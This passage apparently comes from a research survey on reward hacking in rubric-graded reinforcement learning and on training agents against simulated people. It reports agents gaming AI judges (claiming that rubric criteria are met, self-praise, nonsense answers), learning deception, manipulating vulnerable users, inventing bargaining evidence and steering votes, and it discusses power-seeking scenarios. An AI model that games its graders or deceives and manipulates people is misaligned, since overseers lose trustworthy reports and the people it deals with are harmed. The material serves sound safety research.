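Suppose the candle maker's rubric has four criteria, and the judge returns these verdicts after reading one episode:

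| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Explains honestly why the firm needs a lower price | +4 | true |
| Confirms the quantity and the delivery date | +2 | false |
| Thanks the representative | +1 | true |
| Invents an offer from a rival supplier | −3 | false |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical procedure. The judge receives the task, the agent's text and all the criteria at once. For each criterion it writes a short explanation, followed by "true" or "false". Ordinary code then calculates

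reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

and ignores the minus signs. Here this gives (4 + 1 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, instead subtract the penalties and divide by the positive weights alone, which would give 5/7, or about 0.71. GRPO calculates the same advantages either way, because changing the formula shifts and stretches all the scores in a group equally.

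A rubric is easier to inspect than a single overall mark because a developer can see how many points each criterion earned. But the judge can be wrong about any criterion. If the agent had invented a rival offer, nothing in the emails would have contradicted it, and the judge would probably still have awarded the 3 points for honesty.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

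score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is how well the attempt does what the designer wanted. Noise is the random variation between one grading and the next. It slows training, but it favours no particular behaviour and averages out over many attempts. Bias is the amount the judge consistently adds to the score for features that should not count, such as length or a confident tone. Reward hacking occurs when average bias rises while average true quality stays the same or falls.

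Suppose every attempt at the jar deal has a true quality of 0.50, and the judge adds 0.20 whenever the agent's last email declares that all points have been settled to everyone's satisfaction. At first, one attempt in ten contains this sentence. In a group of eight with one such attempt, that attempt earns 0.70 and the others 0.50. GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, exactly as if it had been the only real success. The sentence becomes more frequent:

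| Attempts with the sentence | Average true quality | Average bias | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The developer sees only the last column. Training would favor the sentence even if it reduced quality. If the sentence replaced the delivery date and lowered true quality by 0.10, an attempt that used it would still score 0.10 higher than one that didn't, so the average score would end at 0.60 while quality fell to 0.40.

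Researchers knew of this pattern before rubrics became common. Earlier systems used a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to give each answer a single score. According to *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that as training against a reward model continued, the true reward rose, peaked and then declined.

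Training with rubrics produces the same rise and fall. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with OpenAI's cheap GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 updates, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers on a separate medical test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also makes mistakes, but strictness alone would have lowered its scores throughout training, not made them fall after a peak.

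### Tricks that work on judges

In ordinary training, many biases act at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers, so Wang, Hao and colleagues added biases of their own. One judge graded the answer by the rubric, and another gave a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature: certain words, a certain format, a phrase of good wishes, or praise of the answer itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bonus on following instructions and answering health questions.

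The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between update 68 and update 478. It started earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced the two together. On a health benchmark, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Real judges have flaws of this kind without anyone adding them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare answers to maths problems with the correct solution. Some accept a lone opening bracket, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. To predict which flaw an agent will exploit first, the researchers calculated

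exposure = how often the agent produces the trick × how often the judge accepts it

A trick that appears in 2% of attempts and fools the judge 60% of the time earns 1.2 rewards per 100 attempts. One that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns 0.9, so agents should learn the more common trick first. Small models rarely produce such tricks on their own, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in the agents' earlier training. Agents exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs, and in all 12 the trick with the highest exposure (its frequency multiplied by its success rate) emerged first.

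High accuracy on ordinary answers does not show that a judge will withstand training. One judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, yet agents exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems. Another graded 93.3% correctly, and agents exploited it in only one of three. Agents exploited judges only on hard problems. When honest success is rare, a trick is often the only rewarded attempt in its group and gets a very large advantage. This matters for strategic agents because a task such as winning control of an institution would be extremely hard.

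The most blatant way to fool an AI judge is to claim that the answer meets its criteria. Wang, Shi and colleagues first had a small model imitate science answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score. They then trained the small model with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 updates, 75.2% of its answers contained phrases typical of such claims. One task asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". It received full marks without deriving anything. A differently trained model that supplied actual formulas scored 0.648.

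The researchers then had the same judge regrade the suspicious answers, with instructions not to give credit for such claims. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422. Before the regrading, all eight answers in 41.2% of the groups had received full marks, so the rubric score could no longer be used to separate good answers from bad ones in those groups. In another run, the larger model had no instructions to maximize the score, and the agent used a different trick. It wrote outlines that included the instruction "provide a quantitative example" without an actual example.

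Exploitation can also be hard to see. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and regularly checked the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. They counted a mark as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of wrong marks rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the apparent progress was false by the end.

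GPT-4o-mini made three kinds of mistake about equally often. It marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer covered only some of them, read things into the answer, or accepted a remark on the right topic in place of the specific point. As an example of the first mistake, in the jar rubric it might credit an email that confirms the quantity but not the delivery date.

### Flaws in the rubric

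An agent can also raise its score when the judge applies the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues trained another medical model with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and had the three top models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. Those models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

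Training made the answers more complete, by about one point on a seven-point scale, but also less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% depended on the absence of errors and other faults. This imbalance may explain the result, though the experiment did not vary it. The imbalance is hard to avoid because listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it.

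Language models now write many rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full points on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. A second model, which had read the rubric and tried to maximize its score, answered 0.0% and received 100 points out of 100. An honest answer explaining that the documents give no such probability received 36.

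Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. For 11 rubric-writing models, this happened on 8 to 26% of 150 questions. On the 45 hardest questions, it happened at least 36% of the time, but never with rubrics that followed a careful statement of what the evidence permits. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on which model classifies answers as dishonest. For one set of 45 answers, the rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the classifier, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment involved no training, and the attacking model could read the rubric, whereas an agent in training has to find its weaknesses by trial and error.

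### Defences and their measured effects

One defence is to use a stronger judge, such as GPT-OSS-120B in place of GPT-4o-mini. Another is to use several judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much using several judges helps. Nine models from seven families labelled how pairs of sentences relate logically, and Kohli compared their majority vote with that of 100 people.

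Rubric dropout, a method from Yang, Guo and colleagues, leaves out a random selection of the criteria at each update. All attempts in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, but a trick that satisfies only one criterion no longer earns reward every time.

A designer can also repair the rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that it is bad, and a third revises the rubric to catch the fault. This repeats for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric that checks only the name of France's capital gives full marks to an answer that places Paris in Asia, so the repair adds a check that catches this error.

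Finally, code can check part of the judge's work. When Wang, Shi and colleagues regraded their answers, the judge had to quote the passage that met each criterion, and a program removed the credit if the quotation was missing or only a heading. In *Agent World Model*, code gave the judge a list of everything the agent had changed in a database.

| Defence | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
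| Stronger judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | up to 65% | 15–21% |
| Nine judges instead of the best one | Correct labels | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Dropping about half the criteria | Stronger judge's score late in training, medicine | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Dropping about half the criteria | Stronger judge's score late in training, science | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Repaired rubrics | Pairs in which the better answer scored higher | 70.1% | 77.1% |
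| Instruction to ignore claims of success | Average score of the exploiting agent | 0.830 | 0.422 |
| Program that checks quotations, added to the instruction | Average score of the exploiting agent | 0.422 | 0.404 |
| List of database changes for the judge | Trained agent's score on a tool-use test | 55.5 | 65.9 |

The stronger judge made mistakes about a seventh as often as the weak one, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. It also could not make up for the rubric's gaps. The medical model's overall quality, judged without a rubric, still fell by 0.95 points on the seven-point scale under the stronger judge, compared with 2.26 points under the weak one. Strong judges are also expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost Yang, Guo and colleagues 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they used it only for occasional checks.

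The nine judges helped so little because they tended to make the same mistakes. For J judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

J / (1 + (J − 1) × r)

With the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine actual judges agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. These figures come from labelling sentences, so the correlation may be different for rewards.

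Correlated errors matter more the harder an agent searches for them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated how far the winner's score can exceed its true quality when a system picks the best-scoring of K attempts. If the judges' average error has a standard deviation of s and extreme errors are rare, the expected excess from these errors is at most

s × √(2 ln K)

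For s = 0.1, this is 0.20 with 8 attempts and 0.37 with 1,000. Nine independent judges would reduce the 0.37 to 0.12, but nine with Kohli's correlation would reduce it only to 0.25.

Rubric dropout reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. In science, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. The advantage remained when Yang, Guo and colleagues extended training to two full passes through the data, so dropout did more than delay the decline. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none. Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same trick and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further.

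Repaired rubrics also led to better agents, with the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. The advantage remained after corrections for length and formatting, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues regard as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. But repairs work only against faults that someone has found. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule to block one trick in four runs, the agent exploited another in all four.

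Wang, Shi and colleagues had more success by changing what the agent learned before training with the judge. One agent wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions, rather than copying finished answers. Its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889 on regrading, and only 1.7% of its answers contained suspicious phrases. This fits the exposure formula, since a trick that the agent almost never produces earns almost no reward.

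A developer can also try to stop training when exploitation begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a monitoring agent that compares early and late answers in the training logs. It detected all six cases of exploitation, and its estimates of when they began were off by an average of 20 updates. Simpler monitors that examined each stage in isolation missed three of the six.

Code had a modest effect on the regraded answers because the new instruction had already removed most of the false credit. It helped much more in *Agent World Model*, where the list showed what the agent had done rather than what it claimed to have done. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues for such checks after a system for improving prompts learned to fill answers with terms that a judge scored highly. That judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the sample used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the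 full set. Programs can confirm that a passage exists or a payment went through, but not whether an ally is loyal.

### Judging strategic success

A medical answer contains most of what a judge needs to grade it, but a strategic episode doesn't, because much of the value of power lies in what its holder can do with it after the transcript ends. Suppose an agent spends six simulated months trying to become the only one at a candle company who can approve payments, and the transcript ends when the finance director agrees. The judge can read her agreement but can't see what she does when the auditors object in the spring, because the simulation stopped before then.

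A judge scoring a board struggle also has no correct answer to compare with. Lyu and colleagues' safest judge, a small model called xVerify, did have the correct solution to each problem. It accepted the nonsense answers on at most 0.4% of problems, and no agent learned to exploit it.

Exploitation is also harder to detect when there is no correct answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues noticed the decline in their agents because a stronger judge knew more about medicine than the training judge did. A stronger judge of the payments episode would read the same transcript and would still have to guess what happened in the spring, which the transcript doesn't cover.

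Asking a judge whether the agent gained lasting influence is therefore like asking the ivermectin question, because the evidence cannot support a definite answer. An honest judge would reply that the transcript does not show whether it did, but training requires a numerical score. A rubric would probably replace lasting influence with signs that a judge can find in the text, such as named allies, promises of support and a confident final report. The agent can produce some of these signs just by writing them, even if nothing has changed in the simulation.

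A transcript is more reliable evidence of what an agent attempted than of whether the attempt would have worked. For example, a judge can see that the agent asked for sole control of payments, but can only guess whether a real company would have granted it, and for how long. Rewarding such requests might therefore make the agent more inclined to seek control without making it better at gaining it, and penalizing them might discourage them just as directly. This is an inference, because none of the experiments with judges involved power-seeking.

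### When the judge shares the simulator's mistakes

A single model can both simulate the world and grade what happens in it. Li, Inan and colleagues used o4-mini this way for their office tasks, and tests in the real software confirmed that the agents had learned something useful. But o4-mini could presumably simulate a calendar program roughly correctly. Using one model for both roles is riskier when its simulation is inaccurate.

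Suppose the same model serves as simulator and judge, and it has wrongly learned from its training text that boards back down when someone threatens to sue. As the simulator, it writes a board that backs down. As the judge, it rates this outcome plausible and approves the plan. Because the same error affects both steps, the judging step checks very little.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the overlap. Suppose the simulator lets an unworkable plan succeed 10% of the time, and the judge approves an unworkable plan 10% of the time. If the correlation between their errors is r, both fail together with probability

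0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9

If two judges each wrongly pass a flawed plan 10% of the time, the chance that both pass it is 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when their errors coincide completely. With the average correlation that Kohli found between different models, the chance is 4.5%, so choosing a judge from another company would remove only about half of these shared errors. Training would then make the flawed plans that both judges pass more common.

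Several studies of judges suggest that such overlap is likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves, and that they overrate models from their own provider in particular. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge. These studies compared judges with one another or with the models they graded. None paired a judge with a simulator, so the size of the overlap between those two is unknown.

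A judge has one advantage over a simulator, even if both are the same model. It receives the whole episode at once, so it may detect contradictions, such as the 1,000 jars on hold later reappearing in the stock. But a false assumption need not produce a contradiction. If every simulated board fears lawsuits, for example, the scenes are consistent with one another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which counts contradictions to find errors that models have in common, acknowledges that this method misses consistent shared errors.

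Comparing more judges' scores doesn't solve the problem either. If every judge gives a plan 0.8, the plan may be worth 0.8, or it may be worth 0.3 and every judge overrates it by 0.5. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Finding such an error requires an outside measure of quality, preferably one that works differently from a language model. For the jars, a record of which offers real representatives accepted would be enough, but for a takeover of the payments system, the measure would have to be a real attempt.

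### Counting money and votes

A designer could avoid many of these problems by using code instead of an AI judge to measure the outcome. Code can read the bank balance if the goal is money, or count the votes if the goal is control of a board. *E-Commerce Bench* and Vending-Bench 2 both score agents by the financial results of their simulated businesses. An agent can't raise a balance by praising its own performance, and counting votes doesn't require a rubric, which could have gaps.

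This is a good answer to the problem of biased judges, and a nearly complete one for the jars. Its weakness is that the simulator produces the outcomes being counted. Suppose an agent needs five votes on a board of nine, and each real director would support it with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. The agent would win about 10% of the time. If a language model plays the directors and makes each of them agreeable enough to support the agent half the time, the agent wins 50% of the time, even though the code still counts the votes correctly.

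The count is more trustworthy when fixed rules produce the result, as they do for the suppliers' prices in *E-Commerce Bench*. But a language model would probably decide how a simulated director votes after months of flattery, favours and threats, and the agent could win that vote by exploiting the model in the same ways it might have exploited a judge.

The reward also depends on when the outcome is measured. An agent can win five votes today with promises it cannot keep next year, or end the simulation with a full bank account just before it is sued. A longer simulation would capture some of these consequences, but the simulator would have to invent them, and its errors could accumulate over more steps.

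## Experiments that train strategic agents against simulated people

Researchers have trained agents to win over simulated customers, voters, travellers, sellers and fellow players in games. Most of these experiments reward success but not honesty, so they offer some evidence of what agents do when lying carries no penalty.

### Competing for simulated customers and voters

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou asked the models to be honest in all three tasks. For example, the sales pitch had to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

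GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 personas. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who wants to get back to her aunt and uncle, and another was a bitter actor who hates his best-known role. The agent wrote two pitches for each product. Each simulated customer read both, wrote down some thoughts and chose one.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred, including the reasoning it wrote before that pitch, and the losing pitch is thrown away. Their own method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each customer thought:

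loss = −log P(winning text) − Σ log P(thoughts of customer i)

where the sum runs over all 20 customers. A choice reveals only which pitch won, but a customer's thoughts may reveal which sentence won it. Both methods are gentle compared with the reinforcement learning in earlier examples. The model went through its 1,024 training items once, and neither method directly made losing texts less probable.

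After training, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items. El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains in sales, votes and engagement are percentage points above the 50% of audience choices that a model would win without any improvement, so "6.3%" means that the trained model won 56.3%. The increases in misconduct are relative to much smaller baselines.

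Two of the three pairs also combine results from different training runs. For example, the sales gain comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, while the rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The table gives figures from a single trained model for each task.

| Task | Headline pair | Trained model | Its gain (points) | Texts flagged before and after |
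|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +6.3 and 14.0% | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% and 2.60% |
| Elections | +4.9 and 22.3% | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | 5.08% and 6.41% |
| Social media | +7.5 and 188.6% | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | 1.66% and 4.79% |

In sales, the 14.0% increase amounts to about 3 more flagged pitches in 1,024, and even these are doubtful. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and two of the checks flagged 2.54% of them both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the third. The social media result is much better supported. The number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49, and all three checks agreed closely. But the share of Llama's posts that were flagged fell from 7.78% to 5.53% in the same task, although its posts also got more likes than before.

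### What counted as deception, and did it help?

GPT-4o detected misconduct by answering one question about each text. For disinformation, it checked whether the text contained numbers that were missing from the source, so an invented quotation would not have counted. One flagged post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article gave it as at least 78. For sales, GPT-4o checked whether the pitch involved an unfair or deceptive practice. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

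El and Zou compared GPT-4o's answers with human labels on 20 texts per question. On the deceptive marketing question, GPT-4o missed 2 of 10 deceptive pitches and flagged none of the 10 clean ones. But ten clean pitches are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent, which would be as large as the rates in the table.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again learned to get chosen more often. Averaged over models and methods, deceptive marketing rose by 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

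The detected falsehoods are too rare to explain why the trained models won. In social media, training added invented numbers to about 3.1% of Qwen's posts. Even if each of those posts had won every vote instead of half, they would account for only 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain. The same calculation for the sales pitches gives less than 0.2 of 5.9 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or forms of exaggeration that the question did not detect. The invented numbers look like a by-product of writing to please an audience that could not check them.

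El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, and the participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time. This match is far closer than in Suh and colleagues' study, where a writing assistant trained through role-play impressed simulated users but not real ones. Reading a single paragraph may be easier to simulate than a conversation. El and Zou's statistical test treats all 925 choices as independent, although each participant made about 24 of them, so the true uncertainty is larger than the paper reports.

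The participants could not inspect the products, look anything up or ask for a refund. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish fabrications. They did not test the campaign statements or social media posts on people.

### An earlier experiment with vulnerable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues reported more extreme behaviour a year earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained assistants on the approval of simulated users, in settings including therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The assistants reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this led to better feedback.

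In one version, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The assistants learned to recognize these users and manipulate them, while treating everyone else properly. This earns more reward than treating everyone alike, because it gains the approval of the vulnerable users without losing that of the other 98%, who still get honest answers.

Such an assistant would look almost harmless in a random sample of its conversations. If it manipulated every vulnerable user and nobody else, a perfect detector would flag 2% of conversations, similar to the rates for El and Zou's sales pitches. A low average can mean either that a model is occasionally careless or that it consistently mistreats a small group. El and Zou's averages can't distinguish between these two cases, although their models wrote one text for the whole audience and so couldn't single anyone out.

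Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations. Both measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. Because the researchers wrote the users' vulnerability into the simulation, the experiment does not show how many real users would respond the same way. It does suggest that an agent can learn to find a weakness during training even when few users have it.

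### Misleading directions in a simulated New York

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated encounters during journeys across a simplified map of New York. Each of 150 Blue agents had to reach a destination without passing certain billboards, while 100 Red agents tried to talk them into passing the billboards, which earned advertising revenue. No agent could see which side another was on, so a Blue agent asking for directions had to decide whom to trust.

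All 250 agents started as the same model with 4 billion parameters. After each round of journeys, Sinha and colleagues sorted the recorded behaviour into desirable and undesirable examples and had a larger model generate more of both. They then trained the two sides separately with a method called Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO. It assigns each example an implied reward,

r = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the reference model)

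where β is a constant. Training raises r for desirable examples and lowers it for undesirable ones. Unlike GRPO, this doesn't require several attempts from the same starting point, which would be hard to arrange when 250 agents keep running into each other.

Sinha and colleagues report that the share of Blue agents reaching their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3%, with 70.7% still passing a billboard. These figures come from different generations of the agents:

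| Generation | Reached destination | Passed a billboard | Reached destination without passing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 76.0% | 26 of 150 |
| Run 8 | 44.7% | 70.7% | 36 of 150 |
| Run 10 (last) | 57.3% | 76.0% | 27 of 150 |

In the last run, 17 more Blue agents reached their destinations than before training, but 16 of them had passed a billboard on the way, so the agents had not become better at avoiding billboards. Even the gain in arrivals is uncertain, because it is about twice its standard error and comes from the best of nine trained generations. Five of the nine did no better than the untrained agents.

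Blue agents rejected more than 90% of direct suggestions to go to a billboard, both before and after training, but most still ended up at one. Among those that turned down a first bad suggestion, 84.6% were eventually misled. Of the agents that received advice from a Red agent once, 56.6% passed a billboard, compared with 94.8% of those that received such advice several times. The Red agents' persistence probably contributed to this difference, but the count includes every billboard visit, whatever its cause, and an agent that wanders longer also meets more Red agents and passes more billboards by accident.

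The Red agents in *CONSCIENTIA* were assigned the goal of deceiving travellers, although the paper's subtitle refers to "emergent deception". Training didn't make them noticeably better at it. As both sides learned, the share of their encounters in which the Blue agent passed a billboard fell slightly, from 95.7% to 93.0%. Three AI judges also rated samples of the journeys. They agreed fairly well on whether an agent was heading for its destination (0.648, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on how well it had resisted manipulation (0.204). A developer using an AI judge to penalize manipulation would have to rely on the second kind of rating.

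Sinha and colleagues' experiment had no human participants. A real traveller could check a map and might stop taking strangers' advice after one wrong turn.

### Tougher bargaining, with some invented evidence

Bargaining allows a more exact measure of influence than billboard visits, because the final deal shows how much each side gave up. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this measure to train negotiators with 4 billion parameters, using a method called SocialRL. The six training settings were two price negotiations, two tasks that required dividing up a set of goods, a job offer with five terms, and finding a time for a meeting.

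For prices, the reward is almost the same as in the candle maker's jar negotiation. For goods and job offers, Hua and colleagues compared the result with a reference deal that is efficient and reasonably fair to both sides. If z is the value the agent obtained and m the value of the reference deal to the agent, both as shares of the maximum, then

reward = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)]

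where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With m = 0.6, a deal worth 0.4 earns about 0.27, one worth 0.6 earns 0.54, and one worth 0.8 earns 0.82. Improving a deal from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore adds 0.28 to the reward, but squeezing out the last step from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.18. The formula still pays the agent for taking everything, just less steeply.

| Setting | Untrained | Trained in that setting | GPT-5.5 |
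|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.665 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.559 |
| Second-hand goods from Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.746 |
| Job offer | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| Meeting time | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.702 |
| Buying in a marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.985 |

The average rose from 0.389 to 0.619, about the level of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1. In one Craigslist example, the seller asked for $275 and the buyer hoped to pay $209. The untrained agent opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained agent opened at $150, turned down $250 and paid $190.

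Reinforcement learning alone failed at Craigslist bargaining because only 3% of the untrained agent's first offers were below its target price, which left little good bargaining to reinforce. Hua and colleagues first had the agent imitate example negotiations, after which 71% of its first offers were below the target. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 78% and made the agent concede more slowly.

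Imitation also changed what the buyer wrote. The share of its messages that revealed its private target price fell from 52.7% before training to 1.0%, while the share that referred to market prices or similar items rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The simulation contained no information about similar items, so the buyer had invented some of these comparisons, which Hua and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The invented comparisons seem to have come from imitation rather than the buyer's own trial and error. The buyer then had no reason to drop them, because its reward depended on the price and not on whether the comparisons were real.

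Lying also had no later consequences for the buyer. The negotiation ended with the deal, usually after only three to five turns, and the seller never interacted with the buyer again.

Hua and colleagues also tested each negotiator in the settings it had not trained in. Craigslist training raised the marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and marketplace training raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. Otherwise the skill was fairly narrow. The marketplace specialist's score on job offers fell from 0.479 to 0.371. The meeting specialist's scores fell to 0.311 on job offers and to 0.167 on Craigslist, the latter about half the untrained score. Since training on price haggling didn't help with salary negotiation, it may not help much with a task like persuading a board of directors.

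In another experiment, Hua and colleagues had the model imitate GPT-5.2's negotiations, including its written guesses about what the other side wanted and how it would react to the next offer. Agents that predicted reactions accurately tended to get better deals, but knowing the other side's preferences made little difference. Predicting reactions would help an agent gain influence of any kind. But these agents learned to predict simulated counterparts, and Hua and colleagues report no test with people.

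### Hidden roles and steered votes

In social deduction games, unlike in bargaining, players have to work out who their opponents are, and the group decides by voting. In Werewolf, for instance, a few players are secretly wolves, and the others try to vote them out. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on such games, with other language models as fellow players.

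They began with the most obvious reward, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but it did not work reliably. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 at one point but ended near 0.38. In Avalon, a game about choosing teams for secret missions, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the run.

The agents won often enough to provide both wins and losses for comparison, but one player's words had only a limited effect on the result. Suppose a clever argument raises the chance of winning from 45% to 50%. This difference would be twice its standard error only after about 800 games with the argument and 800 without it. In a small group of attempts, luck and the other players' mistakes hide the argument's effect.

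The agent playing the Assassin in Avalon was an exception and improved steadily with the win-or-loss reward. The Assassin can win at the end by correctly identifying a player called Merlin, so the result depends heavily on a single guess. The agent also learned to say very little during the game and focus on the final guess.

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded narrower skills. One reward was for correctly guessing the other players' hidden roles, which the simulation can check against the roles it assigned. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. Its guesses improved most late in the game, when it had seen more votes and statements.

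Other rewards were for influencing how players voted. In a short version of Werewolf, the agent played the Minion, who knows which player is the wolf and has the goal of protecting it. The agent earned reward when other players voted for an innocent player of its choice instead of the wolf. The share of votes going to this target rose by 28.7% for the most successful model but only 2.1% for the least successful. In Avalon, the agent gave one speech before a vote on a proposed team. The other players voted once without hearing the speech and once after hearing it, so Zhang and colleagues could measure how many votes it changed. Training increased how often all five models got their intended result, by between 10.6% and 21.3%.

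Such a before-and-after vote works better in a simulation than in reality, because a real board can't forget a speech and vote again, so nobody can know for certain which directors it persuaded. The measurement applies only to the simulated voters. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent may succeed through good evidence, repetition, confidence or a weakness of the particular model, and that their figures don't separate these causes.

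Persuasion without good judgment could also backfire, because an agent that persuades its own side to expel an innocent player helps the wolves. When Zhang and colleagues prompted one untrained model to plan how to influence others, its side's win rate fell from 21% to 12%. When they also prompted it to keep track of who was probably a wolf, the win rate rose to 34%.

The most successful training combined rewards for reading people, influencing them and reaching intermediate goals such as expelling a wolf. One model controlled every player on the good side, and its win rate in nine-player games rose from about 10% to at least 95%. It then played 100 games against each of nine models that took the wolves' side, and won between 72% and 96% of them.

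This is strong evidence that the agent had learned more than the habits of one opponent, but weaker evidence that it could persuade others. The players on the good side were all copies of the same model, even when a different model played the wolves, so the agent could win votes from its copies without persuading them. An agent inside a company would have to persuade colleagues who think differently from it and from each other.

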